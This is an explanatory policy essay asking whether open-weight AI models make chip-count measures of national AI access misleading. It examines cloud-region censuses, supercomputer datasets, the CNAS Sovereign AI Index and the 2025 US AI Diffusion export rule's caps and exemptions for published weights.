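# Do open-weight models make compute-based measures of national AI access misleading?

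## Why chips are counted, and what downloadable models change

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Analysts measure it in chips or arithmetic operations, and many judge a country's access to AI by its compute stock, meaning the AI chips it holds at a given time. They usually convert this stock into an equivalent number of H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips. Governments use similar measures to decide which countries may buy chips, and how many.

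Counting chips makes sense if anyone who wants a strong model must either train it or rent it from the firm that did. But developers in several countries now publish models that anyone can download and run. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* credits Meta with helping to popularise this practice in 2023. A country that could never train such a model may still be able to use one, so a count of its chips may be a poor guide to its access to AI, to a degree that depends on what the count is for.

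### Making a model and running it

A large language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. The model passes text through layers of connected units, and each weight sets the strength of one connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of weights until the model predicts text well. The finished weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware and software can run the model.

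Training is the expensive part. In its main stage, pre-training, developers feed the model enormous quantities of text and other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. These chips, called accelerators, are built for AI arithmetic, and the most common kind is the graphics processor, or GPU. Researchers measure the computation used in training by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. Further training, which adapts the model to particular uses, needs much less computation than pre-training.

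Inference is running the finished model to get answers. A model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. Each token takes computation to process, which is why many companies charge by the token. Recent models often write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so a single question can take much more compute than it used to.

A closed model stays on servers that its developer or a partner controls, and users reach it over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. People often call such models "open-source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reserves that term for releases that also include the training data and code, which outsiders need to rebuild the model from scratch. This distinction matters less for national access, because the weights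 alone are enough to run and modify a model. But users who have only the weights must guess what went into the model, as the Stanford computer scientist James Landay warned in *Scientific American*.

Two techniques affect how much hardware a model needs. A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its weights for each token, which reduces the arithmetic, but the machine must keep all of them in memory because the next token may need different ones. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 50 at four, with some loss of quality. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that quantised models already run on consumer hardware.

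### From chips to capability to control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for tracking chips. It starts from the observation that models trained with more compute have tended to perform better. This relationship is regular enough for researchers to fit curves to it, known as scaling laws, and developers have invested heavily in the expectation that it will continue. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years.

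*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models how investment becomes AI performance. An investment of i dollars buys a compute budget of b = f_h(i) operations, where f_h depends on the price of hardware. Algorithms turn that budget into performance p = f_a(b). So p = f_a(f_h(i)), and at any one time whoever invests more gets the better model. Both functions improve over the years. A given level of performance therefore becomes cheaper and more actors can reach it (the access effect). A given investment also buys more performance (the performance effect), which keeps the biggest investors ahead while others reach the level those investors had earlier. In this model, a chip count estimates the largest b available to a country, and so indirectly estimates p.

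Chips are also counted because governments can control access to them. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given date, has needed thousands of chips wired closely together, and such clusters are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s, at 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023. The supply chain is also narrow. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Each of these is a chokepoint, a place where one government or firm can cut others off. A government that controls a chokepoint can see roughly who is able to train a leading model and can block sales of the hardware they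 need, as the United States has done to China since October 2022.

On this reasoning, a chip count indicates both what a country can do with AI and who could stop it. Sastry and colleagues list estimating different states' AI capabilities as one use of compute data. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, calls the whole set of assumptions "Big Compute" and doubts that they will last. One of them, visibility, is in some doubt even without open weights. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines whether developers could escape notice by spreading a frontier training run over many smaller sites.

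When a developer publishes a model's weights, countries that did not train the model can use it. The basic model in Pilz and colleagues assumes that actors have only the capabilities of models they train themselves. Later in the paper, they drop that assumption and observe that releasing a model's parameters lets others get past the investment barrier. In their notation, the performance available to a country is then the larger of f_a(b), which it can reach by training its own model, and the performance of the best published model its machines can run. The second quantity is the one that matters for a country with no prospect of training a frontier model.

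Running a model also takes far less hardware than training one. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a single copy of a trained model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, compared with tens of thousands in a training cluster, and that small models need far fewer. They acknowledged that governing AI through compute therefore works less well for small deployments, especially when the weights are freely available.

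### Two readings of a chip count

On one reading, chip counts now miss most of a country's access to AI. Once a developer has paid to train a model and released it for download, any government, firm or university with adequate hardware can use it for the cost of running it. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that this lets countries without training chips partly bypass a barrier they could not otherwise cross. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one at only several months. Users can also adapt the model to languages that commercial developers neglect, and can run it where data must stay on the premises or there is no reliable internet connection, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out.

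Running costs keep falling as well. Gomes cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the cost of inference at the level of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A stock of chips that once looked negligible may therefore now be ample for the same work. A commentary in Just Security, an online journal of national security law, extends the argument to export controls, which it says may buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI when open-weight releases spread innovation around the globe.

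People who defend the counts can accept nearly all of that, but they argue that running models at scale takes chips too. One copy of a model needs little hardware, but running enough copies for every ministry, hospital and software team takes a great deal. Sastry and colleagues conclude that most AI compute already goes to running models (inference), citing estimates of 80 to 90 per cent from Nvidia and 90 per cent from Amazon's cloud business. *Ban the H20*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, argues for stronger American export controls on the ground that inference capacity is a primary determinant of how fast AI advances.

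Defenders of the counts can also point out that open weights alone redistribute a model but not the capacity to produce it, a distinction drawn in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Gomes grants that a country can run someone else's model cheaply without gaining the capacity to train one or fit one to its own institutions. On this view, a country with few chips has a small amount of AI that others designed, and its low count is a fair description.

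The evidence on each side is weaker than it seems. The inference shares are several years old and come from firms that serve vast numbers of customers, so they are a poor guide to what a police force or a planning ministry would need. The 280-fold fall in cost applies to a level of performance that was already modest by 2024, and a country that wants the best current open model has to run something much larger.

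The release of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, offers evidence for both sides. Moonshot unveiled the model on July 17, 2026, and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, Scientific American reported. *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) reports that the company published the weights on July 27. Anyone with enough hardware could then run the model without waiting for Moonshot to add capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, had predicted that the release would unlock computing capacity that others had built. Moonshot's chip shortage thus limited its own service more than it limited use of the model, but the capacity that the release unlocked belonged to those who already had chips.

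### Three tests for a count

Some of this disagreement arises because people use a single number for several purposes. We can separate these by asking whether the chip count is wrong about what a country can run, whether it is wrong about how countries rank, and whether it is wrong about who can cut off access.

Suppose that a strong open-weight model needs 20 accelerators for each running copy, and that country A has 100,000 accelerators while country B has 200. B can run ten copies of the same model as A, but an analyst who treats chip counts as a sign of frontier capability would mistakenly class B as having none. The counts do rank the two countries correctly, at least by volume, because A can run 5,000 copies, 500 times as many as B. Even that ranking could mislead if A's chips were busy serving customers abroad, or if a task needed only a few copies. Now suppose that A's agencies rely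 on a closed model from a foreign company, while B's agencies run downloaded weights on machines at home. A foreign government could cut off A's access to its model overnight but not B's, and an analyst could not see this difference from the chip counts.

Cutting off access needs particular care because models and chips are supplied separately. The host of a closed model can monitor its use, limit it, revoke a customer's access or discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that the developer loses all of them over a downloaded copy. The American developer Anthropic used such a power in June 2026, when it disabled two models for all its customers worldwide after a US export order. Khawam (2026) opens *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* with this episode. By contrast, a government can run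 open weights on isolated machines with no tie to the developer, as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes of two models that OpenAI released in August 2025.

Lasting access to chips is harder for a country to secure than lasting access to model weights. Chips wear out, and next year's open model may need more of them. If a country rents chips in a foreign data centre, a foreign government may be able to interfere with its access to them, regardless of how the weights are licensed. Khawam argues that export controls can still work once weights are public, provided governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

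### Why coercion is the hard case

More chips are nearly always useful to an economy, because there is nearly always more work for another copy of a model to do. A government repressing its own people, or a faction trying to seize power, may have a more limited goal. It may need only enough capability to achieve that goal, or it may need more capability than its opponents have. A chip count is relevant to these two needs in quite different ways.

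Pilz and colleagues describe performance ceilings, where a better model adds almost nothing on a task and smaller actors catch up with the leaders. One of their examples is face recognition, with error rates down to one in 1,000 on one test dataset. A secret police force that wants to identify people in photographs of a protest needs only a system that is good enough, so its country's rank by chip stock is almost irrelevant.

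Other tasks are contests, where a model's value depends on beating someone else's. The paper's examples are peaceful, such as algorithmic trading and litigation, where a slight edge can bring outsized rewards. Breaking into a defended computer network and fighting an army that has AI are also contests. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large investors could use their better models to find weaknesses before others exploit them with weaker models, though they warn that some fields may favour the attacker so strongly that a better model is little help. An open model several months behind the frontier could be decisive against an opponent with no AI, but might achieve very little against one with the newest closed model.

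For both kinds of task, the number of chips needed also depends on the volume of text. If ten million people each write 1,000 words a day, a state that wants a model to read all of it must process more than 13 billion tokens daily. Even an old model that needs little compute would require a substantial number of chips to do this. If the state already knows which 500 people it fears and reads only what they write, it has fewer than 700,000 tokens to process a day.

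## National chip counts and the countries they class as having none

No one has a complete record of where the world's AI chips are. Cloud companies keep how many chips they have highly confidential, so researchers rely on other evidence, such as chips offered for rent, announcements of large clusters, or customs records. These methods produce different country rankings and different lists of countries that seem to have no AI chips.

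### Chips for rent

In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins sorted countries by the chips that customers can rent there. They examined three large American cloud providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three large Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). Each provider groups its data centres into regions and lists the types of chip available in each. In October 2023 the researchers searched these lists for five Nvidia chips and found three: the H100 (launched in 2023), the A100 (2020) and the V100 (2017).

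The six providers had 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions, in 30 countries, offered at least one of the chips. Besides the United States and China, 15 countries had A100s or H100s, the chips most relevant to training. The researchers called these countries the "Compute North". Another 13 countries, the "Compute South", had only V100s, which may be too slow for training but are adequate for inference. Every other country was in the "Compute Desert". Nine of the Desert countries had cloud regions without any of the chips, and the rest, most of the world's countries, had no cloud regions.

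Some of the results look odd. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, is classed as Compute South because its one cloud region offered only V100s. Norway, Finland and the United Arab Emirates are in the Compute Desert, along with the world's poorest countries. China had more regions with GPUs than the United States, 27 to 22, although most of the Chinese regions had nothing better than a V100.

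The method cannot distinguish a region with a few dozen GPUs from one with many thousands. The researchers asked ten experts, including three from the cloud companies, how many chips the regions held, and none would or could give a figure. The experts agreed that American regions probably held more chips of any given type, so counting the chips would probably widen the American lead.

The census also left out government machines, private clusters, smaller cloud companies and Google's own accelerators. Finland is in the Desert on the map, although it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 GPUs from Nvidia's competitor AMD. Lehdonvirta and his co-authors discuss LUMI and observe that it does not challenge the divide between North and South because it is in the European Union. In India they found only one region with A100s. An opinion piece in Computer Weekly credits one Indian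 company, Yotta Data Services, with more than 16,000 H100s, all of which a census of six global providers would miss.

These gaps do less damage to the paper's own argument, which is about regulation. A government can inspect or restrict a data centre on its territory more easily than one abroad. On this reasoning, countries in the Compute North could demand an audit before a developer trains a model there, and countries in the Compute South could decide which systems run on local clouds. Countries in the Desert could do neither. The paper's aim was not to establish whether a hospital in the Desert could run a downloaded model on its own server.

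The follow-up study *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) added three European providers to the original six. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of 225 regions had AI chips. These regions were in 33 countries, 24 with chips suited to training and nine with chips suited only to inference. Brazil was the only South American country with any, although Argentina, Chile and Peru had each had one V100 region in 2023. Either the providers had withdrawn those chips or the researchers no longer counted them. In both cases, the three countries moved into the Desert without losing any machines of their own.

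The OECD has adopted the method, which Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues set out for it in a 2025 working paper. It now collects the data automatically from seven providers and sorts chips into four tiers. The second tier, for chips that can run and adapt models but not train them from scratch, includes the V100 and the GeForce RTX 3080 Ti, a video game card. The OECD counts a location as having AI compute if a major cloud provider rents out one of these cards there, but it wouldn't count a hundred of them owned by a university, because it looks only at what the big clouds offer.

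The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* warns against treating its results as a definitive measure of success, since a country may reasonably decide to use compute abroad. But the OECD also expects policymakers to use the results to find gaps in "national AI readiness". The trade site OODA Loop went further and summarised the method as a proxy for national capacity, which the data do not support well because they do not include the number of chips.

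### Large clusters and shipments

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compiled a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers from company announcements, existing lists and other public sources, covering 2019 to early 2025 (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*). The United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in the dataset, and China had 15 per cent. The American systems were equivalent to 850,000 H100s, the Chinese to 110,000, and those of the whole European Union to 50,000.

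These totals come from a sample that the researchers estimate covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the capacity meeting their definition, so the true totals are probably five to ten times higher. Coverage was uneven, with about half of Meta's capacity included and none of Apple's. The sample probably includes a larger share of government capacity than of private capacity, because governments publicise their machines. The researchers consider the national shares reliable because they could check them against other data, but they could not tell whether China's apparent rise to 40 per cent at the start of 2022 was real. US Federal Reserve staff (2026) use the data but treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

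For a small country, the definition is a bigger problem than the coverage. To count, a system had to be on one campus and, when it opened, have at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a new system needed the equivalent of roughly 2,000 H100s. A country with 200 accelerators, enough in the earlier example to run ten copies of a strong open model, would have been recorded as having none.

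The threshold also rises as the leading system grows. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if past trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 will match 20 million H100s. Under the same rule, a system opening that month would need the equivalent of 200,000 H100s, as much as Colossus had in 2025, to enter the dataset. A rising threshold makes sense for studying who could train the next frontier model, but much less sense for studying who can run the previous one.

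The researchers defined an AI supercomputer as a system that can support the training of large models, and they pointed out that its location does not determine who uses it, since many owners rent out their machines over the internet. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, published by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, is less careful. It opens by crediting the United States and China with 90 per cent of the compute needed to "develop and deploy" the most advanced AI. The two countries' shares do add up to 90 per cent in its source, the Epoch AI data, but those are shares of a sample of large clusters. Much deployment can happen on machines too small to be in that sample, so the data support the claim about development far better than the claim about deployment.

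Epoch AI has since retired the dataset. It based its newest national shares, published in October 2026, on customs records and estimates of domestic chip production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses this method and reports that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Trade data can in principle pick up purchases too small for a list of large clusters, but they have other gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with large-scale smuggling. It estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's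 compute. A separate Epoch dataset, which sorts chips by owner, excludes smuggled chips. Epoch's chip sales figures cover only dedicated AI accelerators from five large designers, so they exclude gaming cards.

### Supercomputer lists

Some analysts still rely on the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. The Tony Blair Institute (2024), a policy organisation, used it to compare national compute capacity.

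The list is a poor substitute for a count of AI chips. Owners decide whether to submit their machines, and most of the scientific supercomputers on it were not designed to train AI models. Companies' share of the performance in Epoch's dataset rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025. The most expensive government machines cost about $600 million each, compared with an estimated $7 billion for Colossus.

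An analyst's choice of count can change which country comes first:

| Count | What it adds up | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top500, in an OECD study of 2023 | Share of listed supercomputers | 25% | 32% | 21% |
| Lehdonvirta and colleagues, October 2023 | Cloud regions with GPUs | 22 | 27 | 11 |
| Hawkins and colleagues, 2025 | Cloud regions with AI chips | 26 | 22 | 27 |
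| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, March 2025 | H100-equivalents in the sample | 850,000 | 110,000 | 50,000 |

China leads the first two rows, which don't account for the size of each machine or region. The European Union leads the third, after the researchers added three European providers to their census. Only the last row measures the quantity of computing, and the United States leads it by a very wide margin.

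### Projects and use

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) instead lists government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. To qualify, a project needs material government support and an explicit aim of serving a national interest. It must also build computing infrastructure, train or adapt a model, or assemble data for AI. Where budgets are public, the government's contribution must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data. CNAS set these minimums low so that it would not mistake limited funding for a lack of ambition.

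The first edition of the index, in April 2026, covered 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter article by one of the index's authors. By August there were 184 projects, of which 59 per cent are infrastructure and 32 per cent are models.

Open-weight models appear in this index, but a chip count cannot capture them. CNAS found that most countries with model projects adapt a downloaded model to local languages and needs, which costs far less than making one. Of about 63 model projects, 25 disclose which model they started from, and 14 of those used Meta's Llama.

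The index also includes countries that the cloud censuses class as having no AI chips for rent. Chile had none in the 2025 census, yet CNAS gives Latam-GPT, a Chilean project, as an example of a national model. Ghana had none in either census, but CNAS (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Ghana and South Africa launched the first computing projects in sub-Saharan Africa to enter the index. The United Arab Emirates, another Desert country in 2023, and Japan now account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that CNAS tracks. One Emirati project is a cloud in Abu Dhabi with more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a newer generation than the H100. The American company Oracle operates it. Neither census covered Oracle, so the researchers would not have counted this cloud.

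A country's inclusion in the index is still weak evidence of how much AI it uses. CNAS counts announced plans together with money already spent, and it excludes contracts that only buy access to a commercial service. A ministry running an unmodified open model on servers it already owns would probably not qualify either, because a model project has to involve training or adaptation. Yet this may be the most obvious way for a government with little money to start using AI.

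Microsoft and Anthropic publish measures of AI use by country. According to OODA Loop's summary, Microsoft's October 2025 report stresses that sharing the benefits of AI requires access to compute, and it links infrastructure investment to productivity gains. If that link were close, a country's chip count would also be a fair guide to its AI use.

Company data cannot settle the question, however, because a firm can count the requests its own service receives from each country but not the use of open models on other people's machines. If every agency in a country switched from a foreign chatbot to downloaded weights, the country's recorded use would fall even if its actual use stayed the same. These figures are therefore least reliable for the countries that depend most on open models.

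### How the counts do on the three tests

National chip counts mostly err by understating what a country can run. A high count is decent evidence that a country has hardware for large models, even if foreign customers are using it. A count of zero is weak evidence, because the country may have no AI chips, or its chips may be in a public supercomputer like LUMI, with a local cloud company, in a cluster below the threshold, or in ordinary gaming computers. How serious this is depends on how good a model the uncounted machines can run and for how many people, which no chip count can measure.

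Rankings are more reliable at the top. Where researchers measure the quantity of AI computing, the United States leads by a wide margin, and no plausible number of uncounted gaming cards would close the gap with the European Union. Further down, the order often depends on the method. In 2023, Ireland had two cloud regions with A100s, as many as the United Kingdom and one more than Germany. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that this may reflect Ireland's role as a base for the big cloud companies, so the count is weak evidence that people in Ireland have more access to AI than people in Germany.

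The counts are least useful for showing who can cut off access, because most of them record where chips are but not who controls them. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish between the country where a data centre is located, the nationality of the company that owns it, and the nationality of the firm that supplied its chips. ITPro reports that even on the first two measures alone, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have domestically owned data centres on their own soil. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Those companies have to obey American law wherever their data centres are.

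Counting by owner instead of territory would not fix this. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, mapped positions in the AI supply chain, from materials to services. Companies headquartered in Switzerland held nine positions, but only one of those activities took place in Switzerland. Vietnam had one position by headquarters and four by territory. Liu and Turobov caution that neither hosting a company's headquarters nor hosting its activities is enough to give a government control.

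Governments that build their own data centres to avoid foreign clouds face the same difficulty. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, and CNAS concludes that such projects only shift the dependence on American technology from one layer to another. The Abu Dhabi cloud serves the Emirati government, but an American company runs it on American chips. A chip count would still credit all 4,000 chips to the United Arab Emirates because they are on Emirati territory.

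## The 2025 US export rule that capped chips and exempted open weights

The chip counts described so far are researchers' estimates. In January 2025 the US government wrote a chip count into law, limiting how much AI hardware most of the world could buy. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set this limit. It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls. The regulation also restricted the weights of the strongest closed models but exempted published weights.

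Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Shortly before that date, the bureau, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The rule is therefore evidence of how officials reasoned about chips and weights, but it produced no results that could be used to judge their reasoning.

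### What the cap covered

The bureau sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips almost freely. Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran, could expect to be refused any quantity. All other countries, including India, Israel, Switzerland and Yemen, were in the middle tier. The bureau would normally approve sales to a middle-tier country until they reached 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), and would then refuse further sales. This cap applied to total sales from 2025 to 2027, though a government could double it by giving the United States security assurances.

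TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 15,800 TPP, so the cap equaled roughly 50,000 H100s. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the same figure. CSIS, a Washington think tank, calculated a more exact 49,901, according to the market research firm TrendForce.

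A country could hold far more chips than that without breaking the rule. Chips exported before 2025 did not count towards the cap, nor did powerful chips designed for uses outside data centres, such as gaming cards, which had their own exception. A company that accepted strict security conditions could become a "validated end user" with a separate allowance in each country. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the bureau's guide to the rule, confirms that these allowances did not count towards the country's cap.

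Small orders did not count toward the cap either. Each buyer in a middle-tier country could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required advance notice only for shipments of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s) or more. TrendForce's summary omits this threshold and describes prior notification as a requirement for all these orders. For smaller shipments, the exporter had 30 days after shipping to send the bureau a certificate from the buyer. The exception did not limit the number of buyers in a country, so 30 unrelated firms could have imported more in one year than the cap allowed in three.

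The smallest documented H100 set-up for Kimi K3, the largest open model of mid-2026, uses 32 chips. Together they provide about 500,000 TPP, or 0.06 per cent of the cap.

| Quantity in the rule | TPP | H100s | Copies of Kimi K3 at 32 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment requiring advance notice | 3.2 million | about 200 | 6 |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 | 53 |
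| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 50,000 | about 1,560 |
| One validated company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | about 320,000 | about 10,000 |

A ministry in a middle-tier country could have bought those 32 chips with no licence and no advance notice. The purchase would not have appeared on the bureau's planned public dashboard of the TPP it had licensed to each country. If the ministry had been the country's only buyer, the dashboard would have shown zero while the ministry was running one of the world's strongest open models.

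### The control on closed weights

The bureau treated training compute as "a reasonable proxy" for how well a model performs, so it required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The requirement also applied to models trained in other countries on chips made with American technology. The bureau would refuse licences by default for buyers from outside the allied countries, because a single theft could give a hostile group a permanent copy. Companies from the United States and its allies could still store such weights in most countries if they met security conditions.

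The rule put no new restriction on using these models over the internet. A hospital in a middle-tier country could keep sending questions to a closed model in an American data centre, regardless of how many chips its own country had.

If chips in a large training run achieve 40 per cent of their peak speed, 50,000 H100s working together would reach the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations in about two months. The 1,700 in a small buyer's yearly allowance would need nearly five years, and 32 would need about 250 years, yet 32 are enough to run Kimi K3. A country's total TPP is therefore a fair guide to whether it could train a model of this size, but a very poor guide to whether it could run one that somebody else has published.

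### Two exemptions, one of them moving

The bureau exempted all published weights from the control. Users could also train a published model for at least another 2 × 10^25 operations without losing the exemption. That is generous for adapting a model to a national language, since 1,700 H100s would need almost a year to perform that many operations.

A second exemption covered closed models that were no better than what anyone could download. The bureau reasoned that nobody planning an attack would bother to steal a closed model when a stronger one was freely available. The control did not apply to a model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced published model on a set of widely used benchmarks. A closed model therefore needed a licence only if its training exceeded both that number of operations and 10^26.

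Suppose the best open-weight model takes 6 × 10^25 operations to match. That is below 10^26, so the threshold stays where the bureau set it. If someone later publishes the weights of a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to match, the threshold rises to that figure. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations then no longer needs a licence, although no official has amended the rule. Developers could classify their own models, so they would not have to apply. The publisher could be based anywhere, so a company in China, which the rule was meant to hold back, could have loosened an American export control.

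In its press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the bureau described this exemption as covering any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if training the closed model took more than 10^26 operations. This description and the technical wording give the same result as long as stronger models take more compute to train, but they differ when an open developer is unusually efficient. For example, an open model trained with only 5 × 10^25 operations might outperform a closed one trained with 2 × 10^26. The closed model would be exempt under the press release's description. Under the technical wording, N is at most 5 × 10^25, so the threshold remains 10^26 and the closed model still needs a licence.

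Under the press release's version of the rule, the release of Kimi K3's weights might have loosened the control by July 2026. Scientific American reports that on benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 usually outscores the closed models Claude Opus 4.8, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, but not Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If the rule had still been in force and American officials had accepted those results, the release would have ended the licence requirement for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but not for Fable 5. Different benchmarks could have changed the outcome. The threshold would also stop rising if developers stopped releasing the weights of their best models. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* notes that China was reportedly considering limits on open releases that month.

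### Why the government left open weights alone

The bureau gave several reasons for exempting published weights. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, partly because the open models had used less compute and partly because closed developers kept better algorithms to themselves. Open weights also let small research groups study safety and defend against cyberattacks, small companies build products such as translation tools, and governments examine the models for risks. The bureau concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now".

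The first two reasons describe the state of the technology in January 2025, and the bureau promised to keep watching for new risks. The bureau also expected foreign developers to keep releasing increasingly powerful models, which would make controls on anything behind the frontier ineffective, and this reasoning has held up better. The officials who set the chip cap assumed that capable models would spread, and they tried to control only the most advanced ones.

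They also had a warning from another part of the Commerce Department, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which published a report on open-weight models in July 2024. Its chapter on foreign policy, NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, found that open weights could let "countries of concern" avoid American policies meant to limit their computing power. A country that downloaded a strong model could get similar performance while spending less on chips. Its army or intelligence services could also use the model without the American developer knowing.

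OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted state-linked hackers who were using its models, and that it could not have done so if they had been running downloaded weights. NTIA also concluded from this that hostile states may use closed models even when open ones are available.

NTIA described the additional military risk from open weights as unknown. Rather than call for restrictions, it recommended that officials monitor the gap between open and closed models and act if the evidence crossed set thresholds. Its analysis assumed that the United States was the main source of strong open models. By August 2026, Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba led in open weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). An American ban on publishing weights would have done little to limit access to those companies' models.

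### Does the exemption defeat the cap?

Supporters of the framework can answer that the cap was never meant to stop anyone from running a downloaded model. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that middle-tier countries would still be able to develop any model "short of the frontier". Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the purpose was to keep the infrastructure for frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries. Publishing a model's weights does not undermine that purpose, because a country that downloads them still has no cluster to train the next model. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly think that most states could gain control over running models but could not keep up with the leaders in training, where costs grow by a factor of two to three and a half each year.

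The numbers in the rule fit this account. The bureau set each validated company's allowance about a year behind the cluster size it thought a frontier developer would need. That allowance was 633 million TPP in early 2025, less than the cap for a whole middle-tier country, which was equivalent to 50,000 H100s. By 2027 the allowance was to be 5,064 million, more than six times the cap. On the bureau's forecasts, a country at its cap would have had enough chips to train the previous year's best model in early 2025, but less than a sixth of the chips needed to do so by 2027. Its ability to run models would have grown over the same period, because the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps falling.

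The cap would also have limited how many people a country could serve from its own machines. About 1,560 copies of Kimi K3 might not be enough for every school, hospital and company in a large country. But officials showed little sign of wanting to restrict this use. The White House presented the 50,000 chips as enough to serve foreign governments, healthcare providers and local businesses, and validated companies could add many more. The defence is therefore much stronger for training than for serving.

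Its weak point is the list of dangers the bureau used to justify the rule, which includes mass surveillance, cyberattacks and help with building weapons. All of these come from using a model, and a published model may be good enough for some of them. The bureau had accepted a version of this point in 2022, when it decided that even small numbers of chips were dangerous in the hands of certain military and intelligence services, which is why China's allowance was effectively zero.

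Validated companies had to meet an explicit condition against enabling repression or unlawful surveillance, but the small-order exception contained no equivalent. Small buyers instead had to certify that they would not pass the chips on for uses that export law already prohibited. Any protection the rule offered against a middle-tier government that used small orders to repress its own citizens therefore depended on that certificate, regardless of the size of the cap.

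Parts of the framework's approach have outlasted it. A voluntary process for reviewing AI models, which the White House completed in August 2026, apparently also leaves out open weights, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. The government has gone further than the framework on closed models, since the June 2026 order against Anthropic also cut off use over the internet.

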